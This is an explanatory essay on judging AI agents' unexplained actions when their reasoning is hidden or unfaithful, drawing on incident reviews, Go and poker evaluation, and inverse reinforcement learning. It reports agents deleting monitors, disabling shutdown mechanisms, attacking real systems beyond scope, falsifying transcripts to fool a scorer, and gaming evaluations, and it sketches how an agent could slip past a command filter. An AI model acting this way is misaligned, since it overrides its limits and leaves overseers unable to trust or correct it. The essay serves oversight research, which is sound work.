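# Evaluating unexplained actions by AI agents whose reasoning cannot be inspected

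## What is being judged when an agent's reasons are hidden?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or making moves in a game. Most agents that companies now deploy run on large language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they act. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The trace is the obvious place to look for why an agent did something odd or harmful, but it may be missing, secret or misleading, and someone still has to decide how to interpret the action. Researchers have only recently begun to treat this as a problem with its own methods. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the observation that concerning behaviour does not establish bad intent, because confusion can also cause it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay from the same project,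 calls the investigation of such cases model forensics.

The essay opens with an AI company finding that its coding agent has deleted the code that monitors what the agent does. The agent may have wanted to get rid of its overseer. It may have been trying to make the program faster, since a monitor that inspects every step adds delay. Or it may have misread what the file was for. All three explanations fit the same evidence, which is one command and one missing file.

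### Four questions about one action

People who disagree about the deleted monitor may be answering different questions. Did the deletion turn out well? Was it a good choice, given what the agent could know at the time? Was the agent permitted to make it? Did the agent act for a good reason? From here on, a sound action is one that was a good choice given the available information and that the agent was permitted to take. Soundness doesn't depend on how the action turned out or on the agent's actual reason.

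An action can turn out well and still have been a bad decision. Suppose the agent deletes the monitor without reading it, and the company had replaced that monitor a month earlier and forgotten to remove the old file. The program is now tidier, but deleting the file was still a mistake, because an agent that deletes files without reading them will eventually delete one that matters.

Suppose an agent looks after a database with a security flaw. Installing the repair has a 2% chance of corrupting the data, while leaving the flaw alone has a 30% chance of exposing the data to thieves, and either outcome would do about the same harm. The agent installs the repair, and the data is corrupted. The agent made the better choice and was unlucky. If the company punished the agent, it would teach it to take the 30% risk next time.

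Whether an agent chose well depends on what it could know, not just on what it did know. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a blackout. The choice may have been perfectly good if no record of the fault existed, but with the same ignorance it was a poor one if the record sat in a file that the agent had access to and never opened.

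An agent can act without permission even when it has its facts right. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of several hacking exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the real internet. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company. It then assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared the fictional target's name. The instructions had never stated which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the lack of permission seems to have affected its decision once the clues drew attention to it.

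Showing that a good act lacked a good reason is harder, because one has to find out the reason first. Aditya and Gerson came close with an experiment on Kimi K2.5, a language model whose weights are public. They asked it to improve an email seeking investment for a company. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model disclosed this, typically by writing the concerns into the email. Conscience was part of the reason, since the rate fell to 35% when the experimenters removed the ethically charged material. But the rate also depended heavily on who would receive the email, at 88% for the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Concern about human rights alone is unlikely to explain why the rate was so much lower for the regulator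 than for the board. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake mattered as well. It would be too strong to call this a bad reason, but it is not the one an admiring reader would have assumed.

A motive is a simple factor that explains and predicts an agent's behaviour across many situations. This definition, which follows the one in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, is deliberately modest. It allows for a language model that may hold a belief at one point in its text and lack it at the next, and it implies nothing about inner experience. A rationale is a reason that would justify an action, whether or not the agent acted on it. For example, reducing delay is a rationale for removing a slow component. If the agent offers that rationale afterwards but it played no part in the decision to remove the component, it is a rationalisation. The plausible-explanation test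 is whether some reasonable rationale would make an unexplained action a good one. A saboteur can also pass this test by acting when such a rationale is available.

### How the reasoning goes missing

Some agents never write down any reasoning. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The program then searches through possible continuations and plays a move. An engineer can inspect every number in this process without finding a sentence such as "the bishop is badly placed". Nobody is withholding written reasoning, so further access would not help.

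More often a trace exists, but the developer keeps it and shows outsiders a summary, a paraphrase or nothing. In July 2026, for example, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that OpenAI shared with the investigators. The published account only paraphrases some of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. The investigators state that, except where they noted it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. It is reasonable to take their word for this, but readers have to do so without having read the traces.

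A trace can also mislead even when it is available in full. A trace or explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the action. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, checking that the hint changed the model's answer, and then looking for any mention of it in the trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models mentioned hints in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on them. That figure should not be applied directly to agents working on long tasks, because a model may need its written reasoning for a hard problem in a way that it does not for a quiz question that includes a hint. Still, misleading traces are a practical problem. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It based this explanation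 on the models' traces and withdrew it in September. The company now thinks the reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let the task continue, and it regrets making such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

Records can also be lost, shortened or altered. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so the software around a long-running agent periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic stopped one transcript at many points and asked the model, Claude Mythos 5, whether its actions might be affecting real systems. The share of answers admitting the possibility fell to nearly zero after one compaction and jumped to about 40% after the next. If a summary changed the model's stated view, the transcript may contain no reasoning that explains the change. Agents can also alter the record.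 Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, after working out how to run one command while appearing to run another. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer.

An outside investigator may have no record of the agent's reasoning at all. Public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out the chain of thought because it may be sensitive (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). The victim of an attack is no better placed. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in and could reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials that the attackers had touched, but it could not tell which model was responsible (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Wijk and colleagues had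 the transcripts, so they could also examine motive, and they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer of their test worked. Server logs would probably not have revealed this. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the three investigators, has since called for outside researchers to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves.

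### Why the cause changes the remedy

In every version of the story, the monitor is gone and the company can simply restore it. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the agent's reasons still matter because they affect which safeguards the company needs next. If the agent was confused, a cheap filter that scans each command for destructive patterns and holds any match until a user approves it will probably do. An agent that meant to disable its monitor will look for a way round the filter, such as a command that does the same damage in a form the filter does not recognise. Stopping that agent takes sturdier and more expensive measures.

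Shah and colleagues generalise the contrast by distinguishing mistakes, in which the agent does not realise it is causing harm, from misalignment, in which it knowingly acts against what the user or developer wanted. They recommend ordinary safety engineering for mistakes, such as testing, gradual deployment and automatic checks on each action, because nobody is trying to defeat the precautions. For misalignment, they propose better training, along with limiting the agent's access and monitoring it closely, as a company would with an employee it cannot trust.

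Other writers use "misalignment" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to mean a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, and gives the example of a chatbot that threatened a user. This definition doesn't require the chatbot to know that nobody wanted the behavior, so an agent that habitually deletes monitors by accident could count as misaligned. The narrow sense is more useful for choosing between the low-effort filter and the more demanding measures, because it depends on whether the agent would work against the fix.

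Even the narrow sense is imprecise, because "knowingly" can be read broadly. Shah and colleagues apply it to a bias that training has made instinctive, and even to a model that has learned to believe that some harmful action is good. Anthropic classes both biased reasoning and recklessness as misalignment, though a model that has reasoned its way into overlooking a danger fits neither definition well. Such an agent has no plan to defeat a safeguard, but a plain reminder may still fail to restrain it.

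Investigators have good reason not to assume the worst. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have milder explanations. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems. But the ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they cannot show how often alarming behaviour is innocent, and the Anthropic investigation moved from an innocent first reading to a more worrying one.

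Replay, one of two procedures that recur in these investigations, means restarting an agent many times from a saved point in its record to see how often it takes the same action. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports a case from July 2026 in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In Anthropic's review of the case, published that October, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs when restarted from one point in the record, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The attack was therefore not unusual for that model in that situation. Replay can also show that good behaviour is unreliable. An internal Anthropic model broke off an attack when it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on, and the company now suspects that the original restraint was luck.

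To learn why an agent takes an action, and not just how often, investigators use a counterfactual test. They change one feature of the situation and measure whether the agent still acts the same way. For example, if an agent may have deleted a monitor because it caused delays, investigators could make the monitor run instantly, so that deleting it saves no time. If the agent still deletes it just as often, the delay explanation looks weak.

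Evaluation awareness, an agent's recognition that it may be in a test, can distort all such tests. The agent may behave better because it expects to be graded. Or, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes of some of Google's Gemini models, it may work out which misdeed the test is meant to detect and commit it on purpose. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Aditya and Gerson distinguish evaluation awareness from simulation awareness, where an agent notices that its surroundings seem artificial but has not worked out what is being measured, and so has no clear way to game the result. They thought their email experiment was a case of this milder kind, because Kimi K2.5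 behaved almost identically whether or not its trace mentioned a test. That comparison relies on the trace to show when the model suspected a test.

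## Can an action be judged sound without knowing why it was taken?

Soundness doesn't depend on the agent's actual reason, so an investigator who has no record of the agent's reasoning can still judge an action if there is a standard to compare it with. Games provide the best standards because their rules are fixed and the score is clear, so much of the work on scoring decisions from the outside comes from Go and poker.

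### Judging by results

The quickest way to judge a decision is to look at how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) measured how much the outcome sways people who already know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died from it. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, ratings were 0.70 points higher on average when the outcome was good. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards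 said that outcomes should not count, although their own ratings had shown the bias.

Perhaps the students suspected that the physician knew more than the story mentioned. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey tested gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, forty people rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the safe $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

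Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether to keep trusting an agent. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card paying each $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, then switched to the half-red one. Switching is sensible after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red cards, but harder to defend after a red card. A classmate who lost both draws had therefore chosen better than one who won both. But when both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

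Baron and Hershey could explain only part of this bias. In some of the medical cases, a bad result made people give more weight to the arguments against operating, as if the death had drawn their attention to the risk. In other cases they found no such shift, but the bias remained.

The original samples were small, but the effect has since been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The average rating of the decision was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said that results should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success. Most of the others would probably not consider this a bias.

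Baron and Hershey accept that a result is fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, because a bad result makes it more likely that there were warning signs. They add that this is especially true when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Both conditions can hold for an AI agent with hidden reasoning. But investigators can often recover the files and messages the agent had read, even if they cannot recover its reasoning, and the more complete that record is, the less the result should count.

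Using an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. Language models used as judges tend to overlook faulty steps in an argument and check only whether the final answer is right, a known bias listed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

### Comparing the action with a stronger player's choice

A better method is to compare the action with what a stronger player would have done. The investigator restores the situation as it stood just before the action, leaves out anything the agent could not have known, and has the stronger player estimate the value of each option. The loss from the agent's choice is the difference in value between the best option and the one it took. In Go, the value is usually the chance of winning. If KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, estimates a 62% chance of winning with the best move and 61% with the agent's move, the loss is one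 percentage point. Checking only whether the two moves match would be harsher and less informative, because several moves are often about equally good.

In poker, an investigator must take more care to leave out what the agent could not have known. Judged against a reference player that could see both hands, every bluff that ran into a strong hand would look like a mistake. Good poker also requires randomness, because an opponent can exploit a player who always bluffs in the same spot. If the best strategy is to bluff there 20% of the time, neither a single bluff nor a single decision not to bluff is a mistake, so the investigator has to look at how often the player bluffs. For a small enough game, a solver (a program that computes an optimal strategy) can calculate the right frequency. If the player is an AI agent, the investigator can replay the situation repeatedly to measure how often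 it actually bluffs.

The verdict may also depend on the reference player's settings. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to measure how tense a position is, and repeats the calculation at four search depths, from 20 to 200 visits (roughly, positions examined). The overall pattern was stable and fluctuated slightly at the shallowest setting. Anyone who scores a suspicious move should run the same check, although it cannot reveal an error that KataGo makes at every depth.

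### Simulating what could have happened

Outside games, an investigator rarely has a stronger player to ask, but can instead estimate an action's expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by likelihood. To do this, the investigator simulates the action from what the agent knew, draws the uncertain events at random and records the result. The investigator repeats this a few hundred times, then does the same for the alternatives.

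Suppose acting gains 10 points with probability p and loses 50 otherwise, while waiting gains 2 points for certain. On average, acting gains 10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50 points. This is better than waiting only if p is greater than 52/60, or about 0.867, so an agent with a five-in-six chance of success should have waited.

Now suppose 180 out of 200 simulated runs succeed. If the true success rate is 90%, acting is worth 4 points, twice as much as waiting. But the standard error of that rate is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 200, or about 0.021, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.94. Acting is worth about 1.5 points at the bottom of the interval, where the agent should have waited, and about 6.5 at the top, so these runs don't settle whether the agent chose well. If the rate stayed at 90%, it would take a little over 310 runs for the whole interval to be above the break-even rate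 of 0.867.

Extra runs are usually easy to add, but they can't correct a simulator that leaves something out or points that are wrong. If a failure should lose 80 points instead of 50, the threshold rises to about 0.911, and an agent with a 90% chance of success should have waited after all. A dispute about whether an agent was reckless may depend on that penalty, which has to come from outside the simulation.

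### Taking luck out of a record of results

Sometimes the investigator has a long record of results and wants to know how much of it was luck. In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but it was on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to learn more from each hand.

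AIVAT builds on an older method, MIVAT, which corrects for lucky cards. Suppose a player wins 8 chips. Just before the last card was dealt, her position was worth 1 chip on average across all the cards that could come. The card that came raised its value to 6 chips. MIVAT subtracts this 5-chip gain from her winnings, so her adjusted result is 3 chips.

The estimated values can be badly wrong without biasing the corrected results. Let q(c) be the probability of card c, and u(c) the estimated value of the position after that card is dealt. The correction for card c is the sum of q × u over all possible cards, minus u(c). Weighted by the probability of each card, these corrections average zero, because the weighted average of u(c) is that same sum. Poor estimates may leave a lot of luck in the results, or even add noise, but over many hands the corrected results still average what the player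 can expect to win.

AIVAT extends the correction to the player's own choices. A good player bluffs at random, so bluffing at the right moment is partly luck. If researchers know how often the player takes each action with each hand, they can treat its choice like another card and correct for it in the same way. They also replace the actual result with an average over the private cards the player might have held, weighting each possibility by how likely the player was to hold those cards and bet as it did. Burch and colleagues illustrate this with a miniature poker game in which a player holding a queen loses 5 chips to a king. The opponent could not see the queen and would have bet the same way against a jack. A jack would have matched the jack on the table and won, so the average includes that result too.

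In a million simulated hands of no-limit hold'em, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the results from about 26.0 chips to 21.3, while AIVAT reduced it to 8.1. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs only about a tenth as many hands as the unadjusted results would. It used value estimates from a very simplified version of the game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that AIVAT was even more effective with another poker program, DeepStack.

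AIVAT can reverse the impression raw results give. Pluribus, a program that played 10,000 hands at tables with five humans, lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. That result was compatible with anything from a heavy loss to an excellent win rate. After AIVAT's correction, the estimate was a gain of 48 with a standard error of 25, and the program's developers based their claim that it was superhuman on that figure.

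But the correction is open to abuse. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) tuned the value estimates after seeing the Pluribus hands. With one set of estimates, they could show with overwhelming statistical significance that every player had won money, and with another, that every player had lost money. Sandholm helped build Pluribus, and the paper stresses that the original analysis was correct. It advises fixing the value estimates before seeing the data. That is hard to do after an incident, because the investigator usually knows what happened before choosing a reference or a simulator, and could try several until one gives the expected answer. Writing down the assumptions before running anything would help.

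Even an honest AIVAT analysis can't show that a particular bluff was sound. The method's guarantee holds for the average over many hands, however bad the value estimates are, but the credit it gives a single action depends on whether the estimate for that action is right. The method also requires the odds of every chance event, which are known in poker because the deck is known, but nobody knows them for most of the events a deployed agent meets.

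### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unexpected that a professional commentator at first thought someone had put the stone in the wrong place. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. That figure estimates how unlikely a human was to choose the move, though people have quoted it ever since as a measure of the move's brilliance.

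AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would have played its move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol. Its training began with a network that learned to predict the moves of human experts, and further training then adjusted the network towards winning (Silver, 2016). A network that predicts experts will give a very low probability to any move that no expert would consider, whether it is brilliant or terrible. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat in the match, was also given a probability of 1 in 10,000.

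AlphaGo had some evidence that move 37 was good. Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability. That value came partly from a network that predicts the winner and partly from simulated games played to the end. But both were part of the program whose judgement was in question, and in 2016 there was no stronger player to consult.

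Move 37 can now be checked with KataGo, which rates it as good but not as the only good move in the position. KataGo's estimate of who is winning hardly changes over that move and the next few. A recent version of its network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, so a move that almost no human would have played is fairly ordinary for a modern program.

As a decision in a game of Go, AlphaGo's move 37 was good but not decisive, and nobody had to work out why AlphaGo played it to reach that verdict. Google DeepMind still calls the move pivotal and says that it helped AlphaGo win. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, presents it as the play that demonstrated the potential of AI. Both may be fair descriptions of its effect on people. A strange move can also unsettle an opponent whatever its quality, as one by the chess computer Deep Blue is said to have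 done to Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### A strong record and a strange move

Even after move 37, it is risky to give a strong program the benefit of the doubt whenever it does something odd. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to defeat KataGo, a strong Go program. Its most successful attack, the cyclic attack, relies on groups of stones that form a ring, and it beat KataGo even when KataGo used up to ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, then learned the attack and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

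Cohen's *The weakness of AI Go programs* explains what goes wrong. A group of stones dies when it loses all connection to empty space, and is safe if it surrounds two separate empty regions. In the losing positions, KataGo's ring of stones encircles an enemy group while other enemy stones close in from outside. The program rates the endangered ring as safe and keeps playing elsewhere until it is too late to save it. Cohen argues that a human can count the free spaces around each group to see which will run out first. The program's search has to work through the same moves in every possible order and may never get far enough ahead.

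An observer who trusted KataGo's record would have approved of each of those moves elsewhere on the board. KataGo's own evaluation would also have rated them as sound, so using it as the reference player would have repeated the mistake. Deeper search would not reliably have revealed the mistake either.

KataGo's developer has tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The developer added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which used 65,536 visits per move. Attackers had won more often against the undefended program, so the training seems to have made attacks harder to find. It did not remove the weakness, though a human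 can easily handle these positions.

Some of KataGo's other flaws look easier to fix. Cohen describes one in which a program passes its turn when it should play on, and loses if its opponent also passes. He suggests having the program check who would win if both sides passed. A rule like this works because someone already understands the error.

A program's win record averages its performance over the positions that come up in ordinary games. The average is least informative about strange positions, which are often what prompt strange moves and which an opponent sometimes creates on purpose. The record is still a reason to hesitate before calling a move a blunder, but showing that the move was good would take an independent check of that position by a different kind of program or a patient human.

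### Where scoring runs out

No program can evaluate a decision to delete a file or warn a company's board the way KataGo evaluates a move in Go. Experts may disagree about the best action and even about the options, since open-ended work has no complete list of them like the legal moves in Go. In the worked example above, the agent could act or wait. Suppose it could also have made a backup first, which would have used up 1 point but cut the loss from a failure from 50 points to 5. With a 90% chance of success, the expected value of acting is 4 points without the backup and 7.5 with it. The agent was right to act rather than wait, but it missed the best option, and an evaluator would notice this only by thinking of the backup.

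Asking a language model to grade a decision is a poor substitute for comparing it with a reference. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) tested systems that decide when to intervene in a developing situation. An AI judge ranked the system with the worst decision score highest, because that system recommended too many interventions in long, confident prose. The setting was narrow, and the paper says the finding needs to be tested on other tasks and against real outcomes before anyone generalises from it. Still, it is a reason to grade the action separately from the text around it.

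A good score also doesn't show that the agent had permission. Suppose the chance of success is 98%, which makes acting worth 8.8 points and waiting worth 2, but the company has told the agent to wait for approval. Acting scores higher because the calculation leaves out that instruction. An evaluator could subtract points for breaking the instruction, but a large enough gain would still outweigh the penalty. It is better to remove forbidden actions before scoring the rest. A Go program does this automatically because the rules exclude illegal moves. If the instructions don't state the limits, as in Anthropic's hacking exercises, an evaluator has to decide what they are before counting any score in the agent's favour.

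## Why does behaviour alone not reveal the reason?

A score can show that deleting a monitor was a bad choice for the company without showing what the agent was trying to achieve. One way to find out is to infer the goal from the action, as people do when they see someone running towards a bus stop. Researchers have studied this kind of inference mathematically since at least 2000, and have found that many different goals fit the same behaviour and that some of the ambiguity remains however long one watches.

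### From behaviour back to reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses a reward, a number that scores each action or situation, and a program learns to collect as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives three algorithms for doing this when the agent behaves optimally. It describes the behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation.

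A reward fits a policy if the agent could not have collected more of it by acting differently. Suppose an agent can delete a monitor or keep it, nothing else depends on the choice, and it deletes the monitor. Any rewards fit this choice if deleting earns at least as much as keeping, such as 1 for deleting and 0 for keeping, 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action earns the same. Requiring deletion to be strictly better than keeping would exclude zero, but Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper, notes that rewards arbitrarily close to zero would still pass. For example, a reward of 0.000001 for deleting and 0 for keeping would meet the requirement.

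Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested preferring rewards that make the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible way to get a usable answer, for instance when teaching a car to drive like a person. But it doesn't show that the agent had such strong preferences, since an agent that barely cared would have acted the same way.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, much as the same price can be given in dollars or cents. An investigator can ignore such differences, but not the difference between an agent that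 wanted the monitor gone and one that didn't care about it.

### The planner and the reward

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent acts as well as possible given its reward, which is a poor assumption when the question is whether an agent blundered. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

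Their paper is about inferring what people want, but the proof applies to any agent that fits this description. It holds even if the observer knows the agent's full policy, meaning exactly what the agent would do in every situation. Any reward is still possible, because for any reward, some planner turns it into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the same policy.

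The deleted monitor is enough to show the problem. Three very different agents would all have deleted it:

| How the agent plans | Reward for deleting | Reward for keeping | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Deletes |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Deletes |
| Ignores rewards and always deletes | 0 | 0 | Deletes |

Suppose an agent deletes its monitor. If the agent picks the action with the highest reward, it preferred deleting the monitor to its other options. If it picks the action with the lowest reward, deletion was its worst option by its own standard, and keeping the monitor would have been better. If it ignores rewards, the deletion was an automatic response that served no goal.

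If investigators now speed up the monitor and the agent keeps it, they learn that the agent does not delete every monitor. But with small changes, all three explanations still fit the behaviour. A competent agent could get a reward of 1 for deleting a slow monitor or keeping a fast one, and 0 for anything else. A perfectly bad planner could get −1 wherever the competent agent gets 1. An agent that ignores rewards could have a fixed rule to delete slow monitors and keep fast ones. All three explanations can be adjusted in this way to fit any number of situations.

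Even plausible explanations of the same action can attribute opposite goals to an agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the four tens. Either way she acts rationally on her beliefs, but the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, reading its code might show which explanation was right, provided that the variables represented what their names suggested.

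### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. By this measure, the three kinds of explanation in the table are all about as simple as an explanation of the behaviour can be.

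To see why, suppose a program contains the true planner and reward. It needs only a little extra code to compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the shortest program for the true explanation. A little more code then turns the policy into any of the explanations in the table. For instance, the program can give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the highest reward. The resulting explanation fits the behaviour perfectly, and its shortest program is never much longer than the one for the true explanation.

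Simplicity can't distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite. The true explanation of an agent's behaviour combines its rewards with a planner that has some complicated mixture of skill and bias. A second explanation reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse the signs back before doing anything else. It produces identical behaviour, and its program is barely longer.

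Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they can't prove it, that the true explanation is usually more complex than the ones in the table, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A true account of a person has to specify where they go wrong and by how much, which their behaviour alone doesn't settle. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In a talk on the result, Armstrong mentioned a much simpler account, that every decision people make is fully rational. This part of the argument relies on evidence about people, so it may be weaker for an AI agent whose developers know how they trained it.

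Other ways of measuring simplicity don't seem to help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the explanations in the table, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the agent ignores rewards in half of all situations and maximises an artificial reward in the rest. Someone could also invent a programming language in which the true explanation is one character long, but only if they already knew that explanation.

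### Clever or mistaken

All these explanations predict the same behaviour, so an observer who knows the whole policy can predict what the agent will do without choosing between them. The choice matters when someone calls a strange action clever or mistaken. A Go move that turns a winning position into a losing one is a blunder if the player wanted to win, but a good move if the player wanted to lose. KataGo can measure how much the move reduced the player's chance of winning because the evaluator has chosen winning as the standard, but it can't show whether the player was incompetent or losing on purpose. Anyone who calls AlphaGo's move 37 clever is relying on knowing that its developers trained it to win.

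The same uncertainty can make it impossible to tell whether the agent deleted the monitor by mistake or because it is misaligned. A counterfactual test can help, since an agent that had misread the file name should keep the monitor once the name is clear. But that prediction assumes that the agent's planner responds sensibly to what the agent reads.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. These assumptions include beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions, which people can't have learned from observation alone. Formal measures of intention also require such assumptions, along with a model of the environment.

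### Assuming some competence

A common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it makes random errors but favours better actions. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. The probability of deleting the monitor is then e^D / (e^D + e^K), so D − K is the logarithm of the odds of deletion. If the agent deletes the monitor in 73 of 100 replays, D − K is ln(73/27), or about 1. The assumption rules out the mirror image, because a noisily rational agent usually does what it prefers. The formula gives only the difference between the rewards, since adding 5 to both would leave the probability of deletion unchanged.

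Longer tasks are harder to interpret because an agent may value an action for itself or for what it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that an observer can still recover the reward of a similar kind of noisy agent, up to a constant. The observer has to see the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. A discount factor sets how much less the agent values later rewards than immediate ones.

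The assumption fails when errors are systematic. Suppose an agent wants to keep the monitor but misreads the file name and deletes the monitor in 95 of 100 replays. The formula gives D − K as ln(95/5), or about 2.9, so the agent appears to strongly prefer deletion. More replays would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. For the same reason, the high rate at which Mythos 5 repeated its attack in replays doesn't show that the model meant to do harm.

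### Observing the agent in other environments

Amin and Singh still assume the agent is optimal but let the observer change its surroundings. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square called y is too, and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't make the trip longer. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which gives an idea of how much each is worth.

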